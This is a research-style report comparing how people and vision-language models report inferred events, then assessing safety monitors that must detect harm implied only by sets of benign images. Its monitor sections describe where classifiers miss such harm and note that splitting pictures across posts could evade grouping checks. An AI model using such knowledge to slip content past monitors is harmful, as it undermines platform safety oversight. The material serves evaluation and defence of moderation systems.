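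The experimenter would run each version many times, and people who don't know which version the model was given would count how often it names the event. The model wouldn't need to name it as often as the students did. A more informative test would be whether it does well and badly on the same *Peanuts* gaps as people. The model may have been trained on the original strips, which are widely available, so the experiment should also include new stories drawn for it.

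The models' answers would be like the students' typed descriptions, but models have no direct equivalent of the extra time that people spend on the end state. The closest measure is probably the probability that a model assigns to a written description of that picture. Reading researchers have found that people tend to slow down on words that language models rate as improbable, so a drop in probability when the bridging picture is missing would at least resemble the human delay. It would also share the delay's weakness, because the probability could drop without the model working out where the frog went.

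## Do people and models report seeing an event they only inferred?

Both people and models report seeing events they only inferred, but researchers have mostly tested people on missing causes and models on missing results. People who watch a clip of a kick with the contact cut out often say they saw the foot touch the ball, especially if they then see the ball fly off. Small open video models often say that a diver entered the water when the clip ended with the diver still in mid-air. People sometimes invent endings too, but no published study seems to have given people and models the same test.

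### The missing kick

Strickland and Keil showed 58 adults six videos, each about 30 seconds long, of someone kicking, throwing or hitting an object. Each person saw three complete videos and three without the moment of contact. The researchers had removed about 11 frames, or just over a third of a second, and ordinary cuts between camera shots disguised the gap.

One group then saw the ball fly away. A second group saw something irrelevant from the same scene, such as a person walking. A third saw the same footage as the first group, with the segments in reverse order. Everyone then looked at 10 to 12 still pictures and said whether each had appeared in the video. One picture always showed the moment of contact.

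When the video had left that moment out, people who had seen the ball fly away said "yes" to the picture 74% of the time. The rate was 51% after irrelevant footage and 47% after the reversed segments. In a second experiment with five new videos, the rates were lower (55%, 28% and 27%), but the difference was similar. The groups did about equally well on the other pictures, so seeing the ball's flight didn't just make people more likely to say "yes" to every picture.

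This error, called event completion, happens quickly. When the picture of the contact was shown first, about a second after the video ended, people wrongly said they had seen it in the video roughly 80% of the time.

The effect is smaller than the 74% suggests, because about half of the answers were wrong even when nothing implied the kick. Seeing the ball's flight added about 25 percentage points. Each group also had fewer than 20 people, though larger studies have since found similar differences.

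### Working backward from the result

A viewer could make this error in two ways. They might predict the kick as the player's leg swings and later mistake the prediction for something they saw. Or they might see the ball in flight and infer backward that somebody kicked it.

Papenmeier, Brockhoff and Huff (2019), in *Filling the gap despite full attention*, tested both explanations with clips from a Swiss soccer match. They told 64 students to watch for the moment the ball was kicked or thrown, and warned them that half the clips left it out. The missing part lasted only 160 milliseconds. In one version of the task, students pressed the space bar as soon as they saw that moment. When it was missing, they pressed more often if the clip cut to the ball in flight than if it cut to something unrelated, such as players getting ready for a free kick.

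In another version, the students answered after each clip and rated how sure they were. The ball's flight again led to more false reports, and the students weren't especially unsure of those answers. A witness's confidence may therefore be a poor way to tell whether they saw the contact or inferred it.

Papenmeier and colleagues then tested 40 more students, replacing the footage after the cut with a white screen in half the trials. False reports of seeing the kick rose only when students saw the ball in flight. This suggests that predicting the kick wasn't enough, because students had also seen the player swing at the ball in the white-screen trials.

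This is good evidence that people need to see the result. Papenmeier and colleagues recognize that it doesn't completely rule out prediction, because some theories hold that a prediction becomes conscious only when later input confirms it. On such a theory, students might predict the kick, then lose the prediction if the screen goes white or keep it if the ball appears.

Researchers also disagree about whether people see the missing kick or only remember seeing it. In *Seeing the unseen?*, Brockhoff, Huff and colleagues (2016) found event completion in elite referees, players and novices. They lean towards explaining it as an error of perception but say they have no clear evidence for either account.

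### What makes people fill in the gap

People might fill in the kick because they have watched so much soccer. Kominsky, Baker and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Causality and continuity close the gaps in event representations*, using animations of machines that nobody had seen before. In one, a bar swings at a ball, which then knocks over a cylinder.

The animations left out the moment when the ball was launched. People who then saw the ball knock the cylinder over reported seeing the launch 71% of the time, compared with 38% for people who saw some cylinders pump up and down instead. A third group, who did see the launch and then the pumping cylinders, correctly remembered it 82% of the time. So people can fill in a missing event even if they don't already know that kind of event.

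The next experiment, with 272 people, varied the ball and its effects separately. In some versions, the cylinder fell over but the ball was invisible, and in others, the ball flew past without touching anything. People falsely remembered the launch 65% of the time when they could see the ball in the second half, and 38% when they couldn't. Whether the cylinder fell made no significant difference.

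Kominsky and colleagues also showed people real videos in which a dart turned into a ball of paper between shots. The swap had no detectable effect on false memories of the throw, even though most people noticed it. When the object instead reappeared about a second too far along its path, false memories fell from 78% to 68%.

A viewer who sees the throw and then the man behind the broken window will probably infer the impact, but these results suggest they may be less likely to say they saw it than a viewer who also sees the ball bouncing across the man's carpet. The experiment differs slightly from this case because its viewers could watch a cylinder topple with no ball near it, whereas a photograph of broken glass doesn't show the moment of breaking.

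Boger and Strickland (2025), in *Object persistence explains event completion*, propose an even simpler trigger. Participants watched a two-second animation of somebody kicking a ball towards a goal or a ball rolling towards a goalkeeper. The ball was sometimes missing from one half of the animation. Participants then saw two versions of a frame, one with the ball and one without, and chose the one they remembered.

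People who saw the ball in only one half of the animation were more likely to remember it in the other half too. Compared with animations that had no ball, errors were 12.5 percentage points higher for the first half and 18.1 points higher for the second. Over eight experiments with 317 people, the effect persisted when Boger and Strickland removed the people from the animation, shuffled the frames, ran the animation backward or put a wall in the ball's way. It disappeared when the test frame contained a different object from the one in the animation. Boger and Strickland conclude that seeing an object creates a memory of it that extends to the rest of the event.

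That may explain why people remember a ball that wasn't there, but it is less clear that it explains why they remember the missing kick. Boger and Strickland asked whether an object was present, and someone can remember a ball at the player's feet without remembering the foot touching it. Their effect also runs forward, from the first half to the second, whereas Papenmeier and colleagues found that the start of a kick wasn't enough to produce theirs. The two teams were probably measuring partly different errors.

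People might make a similar error with two photographs. Someone who saw the boy holding the ball in one photograph might later remember the ball lying under the broken window in the other. Park and colleagues found that multimodal models also put the contents of one picture into another, although a model could do that without representing the ball as a lasting object.

### Picture stories and missing endings

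Still pictures can produce false memories too. In a 2017 study that Hutson and colleagues describe, Magliano, Kopp and others removed bridging pictures from wordless stories and later gave viewers a recognition test. Viewers tended to say they had seen the missing pictures. They had also slowed down where the pictures were missing, as in the experiments described earlier.

*False Memories for Ending of Events* (Raykov, Varga and Bird, 2023) describes an older study that used photographs of everyday situations. People falsely recognized a photograph of an action's cause after seeing only its outcome, but they didn't falsely recognize the outcome after seeing only the cause.

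Raykov and colleagues found that people also invent endings when they describe a video from memory. They showed people 24 short clips, half of which stopped just before the final action. One clip ended with a boy jumping on ice. A week later, a participant wrote that the ice had broken and the boy had fallen in.

In the first experiment, people added something to the end of 42.5% of the interrupted clips they remembered, compared with 8.2% of the complete ones. In a similar experiment where people wrote their descriptions in the same session, the rates were 12.4% and 2.1%. With a different set of clips, also described in the same session, the rate for interrupted clips was 8.4%, so the rate depends on the material as well as the delay.

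Raykov and colleagues also asked people to find where each clip had ended by moving a slider through a longer version. In the main analysis, people showed no tendency to place the ending of an interrupted clip too late. A later, unplanned analysis counted only the endings placed too late, which were more common for interrupted clips (31%) than for complete ones (22%). People may know roughly where a clip stopped when they can watch it again, but still add an ending when they have to reconstruct it.

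It isn't clear when people infer the ending. They may imagine it as the clip stops and later mistake it for something they saw, or they may make it up while writing. Raykov and colleagues found errors at both delays and think both processes may contribute.

### Models that finish the dive

The most direct evidence on models comes from *MoHallBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for actions that models report but a video doesn't show. One part uses clips from 11 sports in which the last action is easy to guess, such as a diver entering the water, a long jumper landing in the sand or a javelin thrower letting go. Chen and colleagues cut the clips just before that action and asked ten open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, whether the video showed it.

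The models were very good at saying that a clip included the ending when it did, but most were terrible at noticing when the ending was missing. The table shows five models' scores for each kind of clip. Each score combines two questions about the ending.

| Model | Score on complete clips | Score on cut clips | Opposite answers to opposite questions | Invented the ending when describing a cut clip |
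|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 99.8% | 5.6% | 94.5% | 66.2% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 99.7% | 7.2% | 92.6% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 95.7% | 14.5% | 85.0% | 57.0% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 56.9% | 48.7% | 9.1% | 54.0% |
| Tarsier2-7B | 98.4% | 30.1% | 78.9% | 5.7% |

Chen and colleagues used two questions because many models tend to answer "yes" to any question. If the only question were "Does the video show someone entering the water?", a model that always answered "yes" would be right about every complete clip and wrong about every cut one. It would seem to be inferring the end of each dive, when it might not be using the video at all.

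So they also asked the reverse, "Does the video show no one entering the water?" For a cut clip, the right answers are "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second. The score is the average accuracy on the two:

score = ½ × (accuracy on the first question + accuracy on the second).

A model that always gives the same answer, whether "yes" or "no", now scores 50%. InternVL3-8B scored only 5.6%, so a habit of answering "yes" can't explain its result. It usually answered that somebody had entered the water, and also rejected the claim that nobody had.

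MiniCPM-V-4.5 has the best score on cut clips, 48.7%, but that is about what it would get without using the video. It gave opposite answers to the two questions only 9.1% of the time.

Chen and colleagues then cut dives at different points to find out when Qwen3-VL-8B starts to go wrong:

| Share of the dive shown | Score on the two questions |
|---|---|
| 10% | 80.4% |
| 20% | 54.2% |
| 30% | 27.6% |
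| 40% | 13.5% |
| 50% | 5.9% |
| 70% | 0.5% |

The more of the dive the model saw, the more likely it was to report seeing the end. It usually didn't when it had seen only the start of the takeoff. But after 30% of the dive, with the diver still taking off, it wrongly reported seeing the end most of the time. This is evidence that it wasn't just associating a diver and a pool with a splash, since both are there from the start.

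A person watching the same clip would also expect the diver to hit the water, and would nearly always be right. The mistake is reporting that expectation as something the video shows.

### Asking and describing

Chen and colleagues also asked the models to describe what the person in each cut clip did, using a prompt that didn't mention the ending. Tarsier2-7B invented the ending in only 5.7% of its descriptions, although it wrongly answered most of the direct questions about the same kind of clip. The other nine models invented it in 36% to 67% of theirs.

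A direct question can therefore produce a false report that the model wouldn't have made on its own. An insurance clerk who asks, "Do the photographs show the ball hitting the window?" could get a false "yes" from a model whose original description was accurate. Asking for a description first would be safer, but still not safe enough for most of these models.

Some of the invented endings may be scoring errors. Chen and colleagues automatically counted a description as wrong if it contained the name of the missing action, such as "landing", which could wrongly include a harmless phrase like "prepares for landing". A second AI model judged the remaining descriptions, with instructions to let doubtful ones pass, and the researchers did some manual checking. We also can't tell from the 5.7% whether Tarsier2-7B detected where the video stopped or tended to leave out the last action anyway.

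Another part of MoHallBench tests for something closer to the backward errors people make. It takes videos of ordinary activities at home and removes an action that usually comes just before or after the one shown. For example, a model might see someone closing a refrigerator and have to say whether the clip shows them opening it. The models scored between 21% and 42% on the clips with an action removed.

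That suggests that some models may fill in earlier actions too, but Chen and colleagues report one combined score for earlier and later actions, so the score doesn't show how often models fill in earlier ones. Their study also doesn't involve a gap between two things the model has seen, like the one between the run-up and the ball's flight.

Chen and colleagues tested only models, so we can't tell from these scores how people would do on the same questions. They also didn't test frontier models, and no comparable results for the strongest models of late 2026 seem to have been published. If a company used one of these small models as a monitor, the same tendency could lead the model to infer harm from a harmless set of images, as the next section discusses.

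### Where the invented actions come from

Models may invent actions because they have learned which actions usually occur together. Chen and colleagues found some support for this in Qwen3-VL-8B, which scored 41% when the missing action only sometimes accompanied the one in the clip, but 18% when the two occurred together most often.

*Mitigating Behavioral Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models for Sequential Images* (You, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives the same explanation for invented behaviour in image sequences. In its example, a child stands at a sink with a bottle of dish soap. LLaVA-OneVision wrote that the child washed a white bowl, but the bowl was sitting on the table.

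They measured how often an invented action appeared in the same captions as the real actions around it. The scores for descriptions with invented actions were mostly above 0.4, compared with 0.05 to 0.15 for matched descriptions without any. So the models tended to invent actions that fitted the rest of the scene. You et al. add that 87% of the model's attention went to text, even though almost 90% of its input tokens came from images. This suggests the model may have relied more on text than on the images, but attention weights are an unreliable guide to what determines an answer.

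They also propose a snowball effect, in which one early mistake leads to others. If the model wrongly says the child picked up a sponge, that mistake can lead it to say the child washed something. Blurring or partly covering the first tenth of a sequence increased invented behaviour more than doing the same to later parts, and changes to the last frames had almost no effect.

This is consistent with a snowball effect, but the opening frames may also contain information that the rest of the sequence doesn't repeat, such as who is present and what they are holding. You et al. also found more invented behaviour in longer videos. They measured the share of responses containing an error, so if longer videos got longer descriptions, each response had more chances to include one.

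The paper's method for detecting these errors could help a monitor to a limited extent. It turns the words for an action into a vector and compares that vector with the one for each patch of each picture. If no patch matches well, the action was probably invented. Removing such actions reduced invented behaviour by more than 10% on the paper's own measure.

In the ball story, such a check might correctly find that no picture shows the ball hitting the glass. But it would give the same result for a good inference and a groundless one, since neither event is in the pictures. An insurer could use the result to correct "the photographs show" to "it appears that", but not to determine whether the ball broke the window.

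### False links between pictures

A model can also invent a connection between two scenes by wrongly reporting that the same thing appears in both. *What's in Common?* (Ross, Bordes and colleagues, 2025) gave models pairs of pictures containing three to seven objects and asked which objects were in both. GPT-4o, the best model tested, got the full list right only 35% of the time. Across the benchmark, models included at least one wrong object in 53% of their answers.

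The models were much better at detecting whether an object was in a single picture. Ross and colleagues conclude that the models can recognize the objects but have difficulty reasoning across scenes. But the gap is probably smaller than it looks, because one mistake in the list makes the whole answer wrong. If its errors were independent, a model that judged each of six possible objects correctly 85% of the time would get all six right only about 38% of the time.

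Accuracy also tended to fall when the objects in a scene were similar. Ross and colleagues suggest that the models may rely on which objects appeared together in training. Models trained on several images at once were about three times as accurate as those that weren't, so this kind of training may fix part of the problem.

This test is about objects rather than events, but a false match could still lead a model to infer an event that didn't happen. If a model wrongly identifies the boy's ball on the carpet behind the broken window, it has a strong reason to conclude that he threw it through. The reasoning would be sound but based on a misidentification.

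### What a fair comparison would need

The two studies differ too much to show whether people or models are more prone to reporting an event they only inferred. People added an ending to 12.4% of interrupted clips in the same session, while the rate for most of the models was 36% to 67%. Raykov and colleagues made people remember 24 clips and counted almost any plausible addition to the ending, which should raise the human rate. Chen and colleagues counted only one particular action per clip and let the models see the frames as they wrote, which should lower the models' rate, but they also chose sports with very predictable endings, which should raise it.

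The human recognition studies aren't a fair baseline either, because they show the viewer a result. A matched test could adapt the picture-story experiment proposed in the previous section, giving people and models the same clips and questions in several versions:

- **Middle removed, result shown.** The player swings, and the ball is next seen in flight.
- **Middle removed, unrelated scene shown.** The player swings, and the clip cuts to something else.
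- **Ending removed.** The clip stops after the swing.
- **Complete.** The clip includes the contact.

People and models would both describe the clip first and then answer the paired questions about the contact. Since a model can use every frame while it answers, people should be able to rewatch the clip. Researchers could then test a second group of people from memory to measure how much forgetting adds to false reports of contact. The test also needs the complete clips, which show the contact, because without them a model that never reports contact would appear to make no mistakes.

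If a model reported the missing contact much more often when shown the ball in flight, it would be making an error like the one people make. If it reported the contact equally often in all three incomplete versions, it would probably be completing a familiar action from its beginning. Chen and colleagues' results make the second pattern plausible for small models, but their study didn't include the versions needed to check.

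Frame sampling would need some care with the soccer clips. Chen and colleagues gave each model 32 frames per clip. For a ten-second clip, that is about one frame every third of a second, which could easily miss the 160 milliseconds that Papenmeier and colleagues removed. The researchers would have to choose the frames themselves or use picture stories, where they can be sure the model received the picture of the boy tripping.

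## Can a monitor recognise harm that only a set of images implies?

Some monitors can recognise this kind of harm, but those that catch most of it also flag many harmless sets. In a July 2026 test, OpenAI's moderation service caught 16% of the harmful sets, while a small model trained for the job caught 92% but also flagged about one harmless set in ten. If one set in a thousand were harmful, fewer than 1% of the sets the trained model flagged would be harmful. The monitors in the test also received images already grouped into sets, whereas a monitor on a real platform may have to find the three pictures that matter among hundreds.

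### What counts as implied harm

To say that a set has implied harm, we need a verdict on each image and another on the whole set. Let a(I) be 1 if image I breaks the safety rules when viewed alone and 0 if it doesn't, and let s(I₁, …, Iₙ) be the same kind of verdict on the set. The set has implied harm if

a(I₁) = a(I₂) = … = a(Iₙ) = 0, but s(I₁, …, Iₙ) = 1.

This is Lv and colleagues' definition in symbols. As the first section explained, a monitor that checks images one at a time can catch such a set only by misjudging an image.

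Both verdicts depend on the platform's rules. If a platform banned all pictures of loose pills, a single-image check could catch a violation in the overdose example from the first section.

Implied harm is also broader than bridging inference. In the overdose example, the viewer infers an event, which is that the man swallowed the pills. Another harmful set shows coloured tablets, a small plastic bag, a digital scale and a larger pile of tablets. Together they suggest drug dealing, but no particular moment is missing. A monitor's score on such sets therefore doesn't directly measure how well it infers missing events. (Two other benchmarks, MIR-SafetyBench and MIS, test how a target model responds to sets of images, which the next section covers.)

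### How Lv and colleagues built their test

Most of the harmful sets began as written descriptions of harmful scenes. Language models proposed narrow topics within seven categories, wrote scenes for them, and split each scene into several image descriptions that had to be harmless individually but suggest the original scene together. The image generators Qwen-Image and FLUX.1-dev then made the pictures. Lv and colleagues also relabeled 640 sets from two existing benchmarks, some of which were harmful.

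Of the final 1,434 harmful sets, 289 are about regulated goods such as drugs and weapons, 270 about hate and extremism, 239 about violence, 207 about self-harm and 130 about financial crime. Another 179 contain gore or disturbing content, and 120 contain sexual content.

Lv and colleagues first used Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to label the sets, and accepted a label only if all three models agreed. The models disagreed about many sets, so the researchers recruited four PhD-level annotators. Two annotators independently reviewed each set, looking at each image on its own before judging the set as a whole. They discussed disagreements with the researchers, who revised or removed the sets that stayed ambiguous.

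Lv and colleagues then added 1,434 harmless sets. They used 2,294 sets for training and kept 574 for testing, half of them harmful. The table shows how some of the monitors did. "Merged" means the monitor received each set as one combined picture.

| Monitor | Images | Harmful sets caught | Harmless sets passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | Merged | 16% | 97% |
| Tencent's moderation service | Merged | 30% | 83% |
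| Llama Guard 4 | Separate | 6% | 99% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Separate | 45% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | Separate | 76% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Separate | 86% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Separate | 94% | 67% |
| MiShield-8B | Separate | 92% | 90% |

Neither percentage means much without the other, since a monitor that flagged everything would catch 100% of the harmful sets. Claude Opus 4.6 caught the most harmful sets, but it also flagged 94 of the 287 harmless ones. The paper reports that 85% of Claude's flags were right, but calculating from the other numbers in the same row gives 74%. Llama Guard 4 flagged only 18 sets in the whole test, 16 of them correctly.

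MiShield-8B, the model that Lv and colleagues trained, had the best balance. It missed 23 harmful sets and wrongly flagged 28 harmless ones.

### Why the moderation services did so badly

Lv and colleagues tested four commercial image moderation services. These services take one image at a time, so the researchers first merged each set into one image. Alibaba's service caught 10% of the harmful sets, OpenAI's 16%, Baidu's 22% and Tencent's 30%.

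Gaps in what OpenAI's service checks for in images, rather than poor reasoning, explain at least part of its score. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide lists hate, harassment and illicit activity as text-only categories, which always score zero if a developer sends images without text. About 48% of the harmful sets in the full collection involve hate, regulated goods or financial crime. The service might flag some of these for another reason, such as violence, but it mostly doesn't check them for the harm they imply.

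If everything the service caught was in the other four categories, and the test had the same mix as the full collection, it caught about 32% of the sets in those categories. So although the 16% fairly measures how much protection the service would give against these sets, it is a poor measure of how well the service connects images. The model is also fairly old. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) still described the September 2024 version.

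Llama Guard 4, Meta's open safety classifier, had training data that included samples with several images, mostly two to five, according to DeepInfra's *Llama Guard 4 12B* page. That makes its performance harder to excuse. In Meta's own tests, reported on a page NVIDIA hosts, its recall ranged from 41% to 69% on text and on prompts with one or more images. Those tests involved judging a chatbot's replies, so the classifier had text to work from. It may have learned to look for harm that one image or sentence makes explicit.

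### A second test, with picture stories

In *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026), Leng, Chu and colleagues tested monitors on 969 hateful picture stories and 990 harmless ones. They based the hateful stories on 55 plots, with two to five panels each, and wrote a harmless counterpart to each plot with similar characters and settings. In one pair, three Black children play in a forest near an adult. In the hateful version, the adult is a hunter who makes a dehumanizing remark after the children leave. In the harmless version, the adult is a park ranger who says it's a perfect day for a long hike.

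OpenAI's service, which doesn't check pictures for hate, caught 7.3% of the hateful stories. Llama Guard 4 caught 1.4%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small general-purpose model, did best of the existing monitors. It caught 67.5% when it received the panels separately, and wrongly flagged only 0.2% of the harmless stories.

That false-positive rate is far lower than MiShield's, but the writing in the pictures may partly explain the difference. A monitor that reads the hunter's remark has most of what distinguishes the two versions. A set of wordless photographs would give it much less information.

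### Does merging the images matter?

If a monitor accepts only one image, merging the set at least lets it see everything. But most of the general-purpose models did worse at catching harmful sets when Lv and colleagues merged them:

| Monitor | Harmful sets caught: separate | Merged | Harmless sets passed: separate | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76% | 59% | 94% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86% | 71% | 81% | 90% |
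| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94% | 64% | 67% | 91% |
| MiShield-8B | 92% | 70% | 90% | 97% |

Merging the images mostly made three of these monitors flag fewer sets, whether harmful or harmless. Claude caught far fewer harmful sets but also stopped flagging most of the harmless ones, so its overall accuracy only fell from 81% to 78%. GPT-5.4 caught fewer harmful sets and flagged more harmless ones. A few models caught more harmful sets after merging, including InternVL3.5-8B, which rose from 44% to 57%.

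In Leng and colleagues' test, merging the panels made almost no difference to how many stories the monitors caught. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's recall was 66.7% with merged panels and 67.5% with separate ones, although its false-positive rate rose from 0.2% to 3.1% with merging. Recall may have held up because a column of cartoon panels still looks like a comic, and models have seen many comics in training, whereas a pill bottle pasted next to a sleeping man doesn't resemble a familiar kind of image.

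So merging isn't always harmful, but a company can't assume that a monitor tested on separate images will perform the same on merged ones.

### Teaching a monitor to connect images

MiShield started as Qwen3-VL-8B, which caught 45% of the harmful sets without extra training. Lv and colleagues had a stronger model write an analysis of each training set in three steps:

1. **Name the relevant things.** The stronger model lists three to five things in each image, such as objects, people, actions or emotions.
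2. **Relate them across images.** It works out how things in different images could be connected, for example by one causing another.
3. **Judge the whole.** It explains what the connected things imply about safety.

The researchers then had the analysis cut to three sentences, one for each step, leaving out details that didn't affect the verdict. MiShield learned to write these three sentences and then give its own verdict. For one harmful set, this means identifying a railway, an approaching train and a lone figure, relating the figure to the train, and concluding that the pictures suggest self-harm. GPT-5.4 treated the same pictures as loosely related outdoor scenes.

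To see which steps mattered, Lv and colleagues trained versions with one sentence removed. The full version got 91.1% of the test right.

| Step removed | Accuracy | Extra errors, out of 574 sets |
|---|---|---|
| Name the relevant things | 88.0% | 18 |
| Relate them across images | 90.1% | 6 |
| Judge the whole | 90.4% | 4 |

Only the first loss looks large enough to take seriously, and even that could shrink if the training were repeated. Removing the step about connections also caused an oddly small loss, given that the task is to connect images. Lv and colleagues suggest that the remaining sentences already contain much of the same information.

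A bigger problem with this comparison is that Lv and colleagues say they ran it on a model with 4 billion parameters, but the 91.1% belongs to the 8-billion version. The smaller model scored 87.6% with all three steps. If the shortened versions did use the smaller model, removing any one step raised its score.

Leng and colleagues provide cleaner evidence that a monitor does better when it writes a description of the story before judging it. When they had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite do this, with no extra training, its recall rose from 67.5% to 76.6% with separate panels and from 66.7% to 80.2% with merged ones, and it raised fewer false alarms in both cases.

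They also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 200 hateful and 200 harmless stories. Its recall rose from 26% to 79%, but its false-positive rate rose from 0.4% to 5.9%. MiShield was also trained to find hidden connections, and it too found more that weren't there, wrongly flagging 10% of the harmless sets compared with 4% for Qwen3-VL-8B.

### Two ways to get it wrong

One harmless image set in Lv and colleagues' test shows tickets or collectibles, cash changing hands and handwritten records. The annotators and MiShield both interpreted it as hobbyists trading, while GPT-5.4 interpreted it as an illicit sale. The pictures don't rule out an illicit sale, but that interpretation requires the extra assumption that the goods are illegal. Clark's rule of building the shortest possible bridge would therefore favour the hobbyist interpretation.

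MiShield also makes this kind of error. It inferred from a wooden crate with straw and some green textured objects that somebody was packing a landmine.

The opposite error is to find an innocent explanation for a harmful set of images. MiShield interpreted the images of tablets, a plastic bag and a scale as showing someone packaging sweets. Changing how readily a monitor flags images can't by itself prevent both errors. The monitor needs details that make one explanation more likely, such as whether the tablets look like any sweets on sale, and sometimes the images don't contain them.

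Some of the labels are also debatable. One set combines a butcher's counter with men in lab coats examining mannequins, and its official label is harmful because the pictures supposedly suggest human butchery. Another combines a meat market with anatomical models of organs, and its official label is harmless. MiShield got both wrong. I doubt many people would give these two sets opposite labels on their own.

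The results only partly support the concern in the previous section that small models, which often report endings a video doesn't show, might also see harm in harmless pictures. InternVL3-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B both invented endings in most of their descriptions of cut clips, but InternVL3-8B wrongly flagged 23% of the harmless image sets and Qwen3-VL-8B only 4%. A model's tendency to invent endings may have little to do with its tendency to infer crimes from harmless pictures.

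### How far to trust the scores

Most of the harmful sets were made by starting with a harmful scene and hiding it, so the shortest link between the pictures is usually the intended one. That may not be true of the pictures people post, and Lv and colleagues acknowledge that their sets may not match those.

MiShield has another advantage, because its training and test sets came from the same process. It may have learned which topics and styles of picture tend to go with a harmful label. If generated pictures are more common in the harmful sets than in the harmless ones, it could also have learned to spot generated pictures. Lv and colleagues also tested MiShield on some categories of harm held out of training, and it got 86.7% right, compared with 84.7% for GPT-5.4. This is good evidence that it learned more than a list of topics, but those sets came from the same dataset.

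The labels somewhat favour the three large models. When GPT-5.4, Gemini and Claude all agreed on a set, their shared answer could become the label, and they would then score well by giving the same answer again. GPT-5.4's errors must mostly come from sets where the models disagreed, unless it gave different answers in labelling and testing. Because the labels favour it, its 76% score is more likely too high than too low.

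### What happens when harm is rare

Half of the sets in the test were harmful, but harmful content is much rarer on a real platform. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put the prevalence on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026 at 0.20% to 0.21% for violent and graphic content and 0.07% to 0.08% for adult nudity and sexual activity. Nobody seems to have measured how common implied harm is, so suppose it affects 1 set in 1,000.

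The share of flags that are right, known as precision, depends on three numbers: the share of sets that are harmful (p), the monitor's recall (r) and its false-positive rate (f):

precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f).

If 1,000 out of a million sets were harmful, MiShield would catch about 920 of them. It would also wrongly flag about 97,500 (9.76%) of the other 999,000, so only 0.9% of its flags would be right. GPT-5.4 would do slightly better, at 1.2%, and Claude Opus 4.6 worse, at 0.3%.

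MiShield would need a false-positive rate of about 0.09%, or one false alarm per 1,100 harmless sets, for half of its flags to be correct. A test with 287 harmless sets is too small to confirm a rate that low. Even with no false alarms, a test would need about 3,300 harmless sets to give 95% confidence that the rate was 0.09% or lower.

Leng and colleagues' results are more encouraging here. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite received the panels separately and described them first, it flagged none of the 990 harmless stories. Its actual false-positive rate is probably below 0.3%. At 0.3%, about one flag in five would be right.

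A platform could also pass MiShield's flags to a second monitor. If GPT-5.4 checked them and its errors were independent of MiShield's, about 700 correct flags and 6,100 false alarms would remain, so 10% of the remaining flags would be correct. The real percentage would probably be lower, because GPT-5.4 is more likely to flag a set that MiShield has also flagged.

How much false flags matter depends on what the platform does next. If it responds to a possible overdose by showing a helpline number, a thousand unnecessary messages may be acceptable in order to reach a few people in danger, but a thousand mistaken account suspensions are not. For comparison, Meta says its enforcement precision averaged about 91% on Facebook at the end of June 2026.

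### Real posts and newer monitors

Harmless sets in a safety test may be harder to classify than ordinary pictures, so the false-positive rates above could be higher than a monitor would produce in ordinary use. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough check. The researchers labeled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky by hand, including 1,000 chosen at random, of which 2.7% broke the rules. In the random sample, Gemini 3.5 caught 67% of the posts that broke the rules, and 55% of its flags were correct. GPT-5.6 caught 58%, and 31% of its flags were correct.

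Those figures imply a false-positive rate of roughly 1.5% for Gemini 3.5, compared with 10% for MiShield. But if 1 set in 1,000 were harmful, about 94% of the flags from a monitor with that 1.5% rate and MiShield's recall would still be wrong.

False-positive rates can also be higher on real posts. Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of Lv and colleagues' harmless sets, but when it used its own safety rules, it flagged 15% of the Bluesky posts from verified organizations, all of them harmless. Those posts contained text, which may have triggered the false positives.

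The Bluesky study doesn't show how well monitors detect implied harm in real posts. Its annotators marked a post as unsafe only if the text or the images broke a rule on their own. If a monitor had flagged a post because its four harmless pictures together implied an overdose, the study would have counted that as a false alarm.

In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) used 50,000 real posts from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu (RedNote) to test a system for detecting hostility between men and women. The system summarizes a post's text, images, video and audio, finds similar past cases, and uses their labels to vote on the new one. Because it summarizes the whole post, it might notice what several pictures imply together. It reached up to 90% recall and 87% precision, but the results don't separate out posts whose pictures were individually harmless.

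Some newer safety models seem unlikely to fix the problem. *Shieldstral* (2026) introduces a small classifier that answers yes-or-no questions about a text, an image or both. Its training data labels an image with text as unsafe only if at least one of the two is unsafe alone, so the model learns that a harmless image and harmless text can't be harmful together. Operators can write their own questions, so they could ask whether a merged picture implies an overdose, but the model would have had little training on such questions.

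Two other new systems may be better suited to the task. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a model that compares content with each of a platform's current rules in turn. In *GuardReasoner-Omni*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason before they judge text, images, video or audio. There seem to be no published results for either system on sets of individually benign images.

### Which images belong together?

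In all the tests of implied harm, researchers told the monitor which images to consider together. On a real platform, the pills, the bottle and the man might be in one post, or in three posts on different days with holiday photos in between.

If a user uploads 50 images, they contain 1,225 possible pairs and 19,600 possible groups of three. There are 230,300 groups of four. Checking every group would be expensive, and it would make the false alarms much worse. If MiShield wrongly flagged 9.76% of the groups of three, it would raise about 1,900 false alarms over one harmless person's pictures. (Most random groups would probably look less suspicious than the sets in the test, but even a rate of 0.1% would mean about 20.)

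Order adds to the problem, because the same images can imply different events in a different order. Each group of three has six possible orders, which makes 117,600 sequences.

Instead, a platform could show the monitor all 50 images at once. The monitor would then have to find the three that matter. Leng and colleagues' stories had at most five panels, so we can't tell from their results how well monitors could do this. Or the platform could check only images that already belong together, such as those in one post, album or insurance claim. That would take little compute and avoid most accidental groupings, but anyone who knew about it could evade it by spreading the pictures over several posts.

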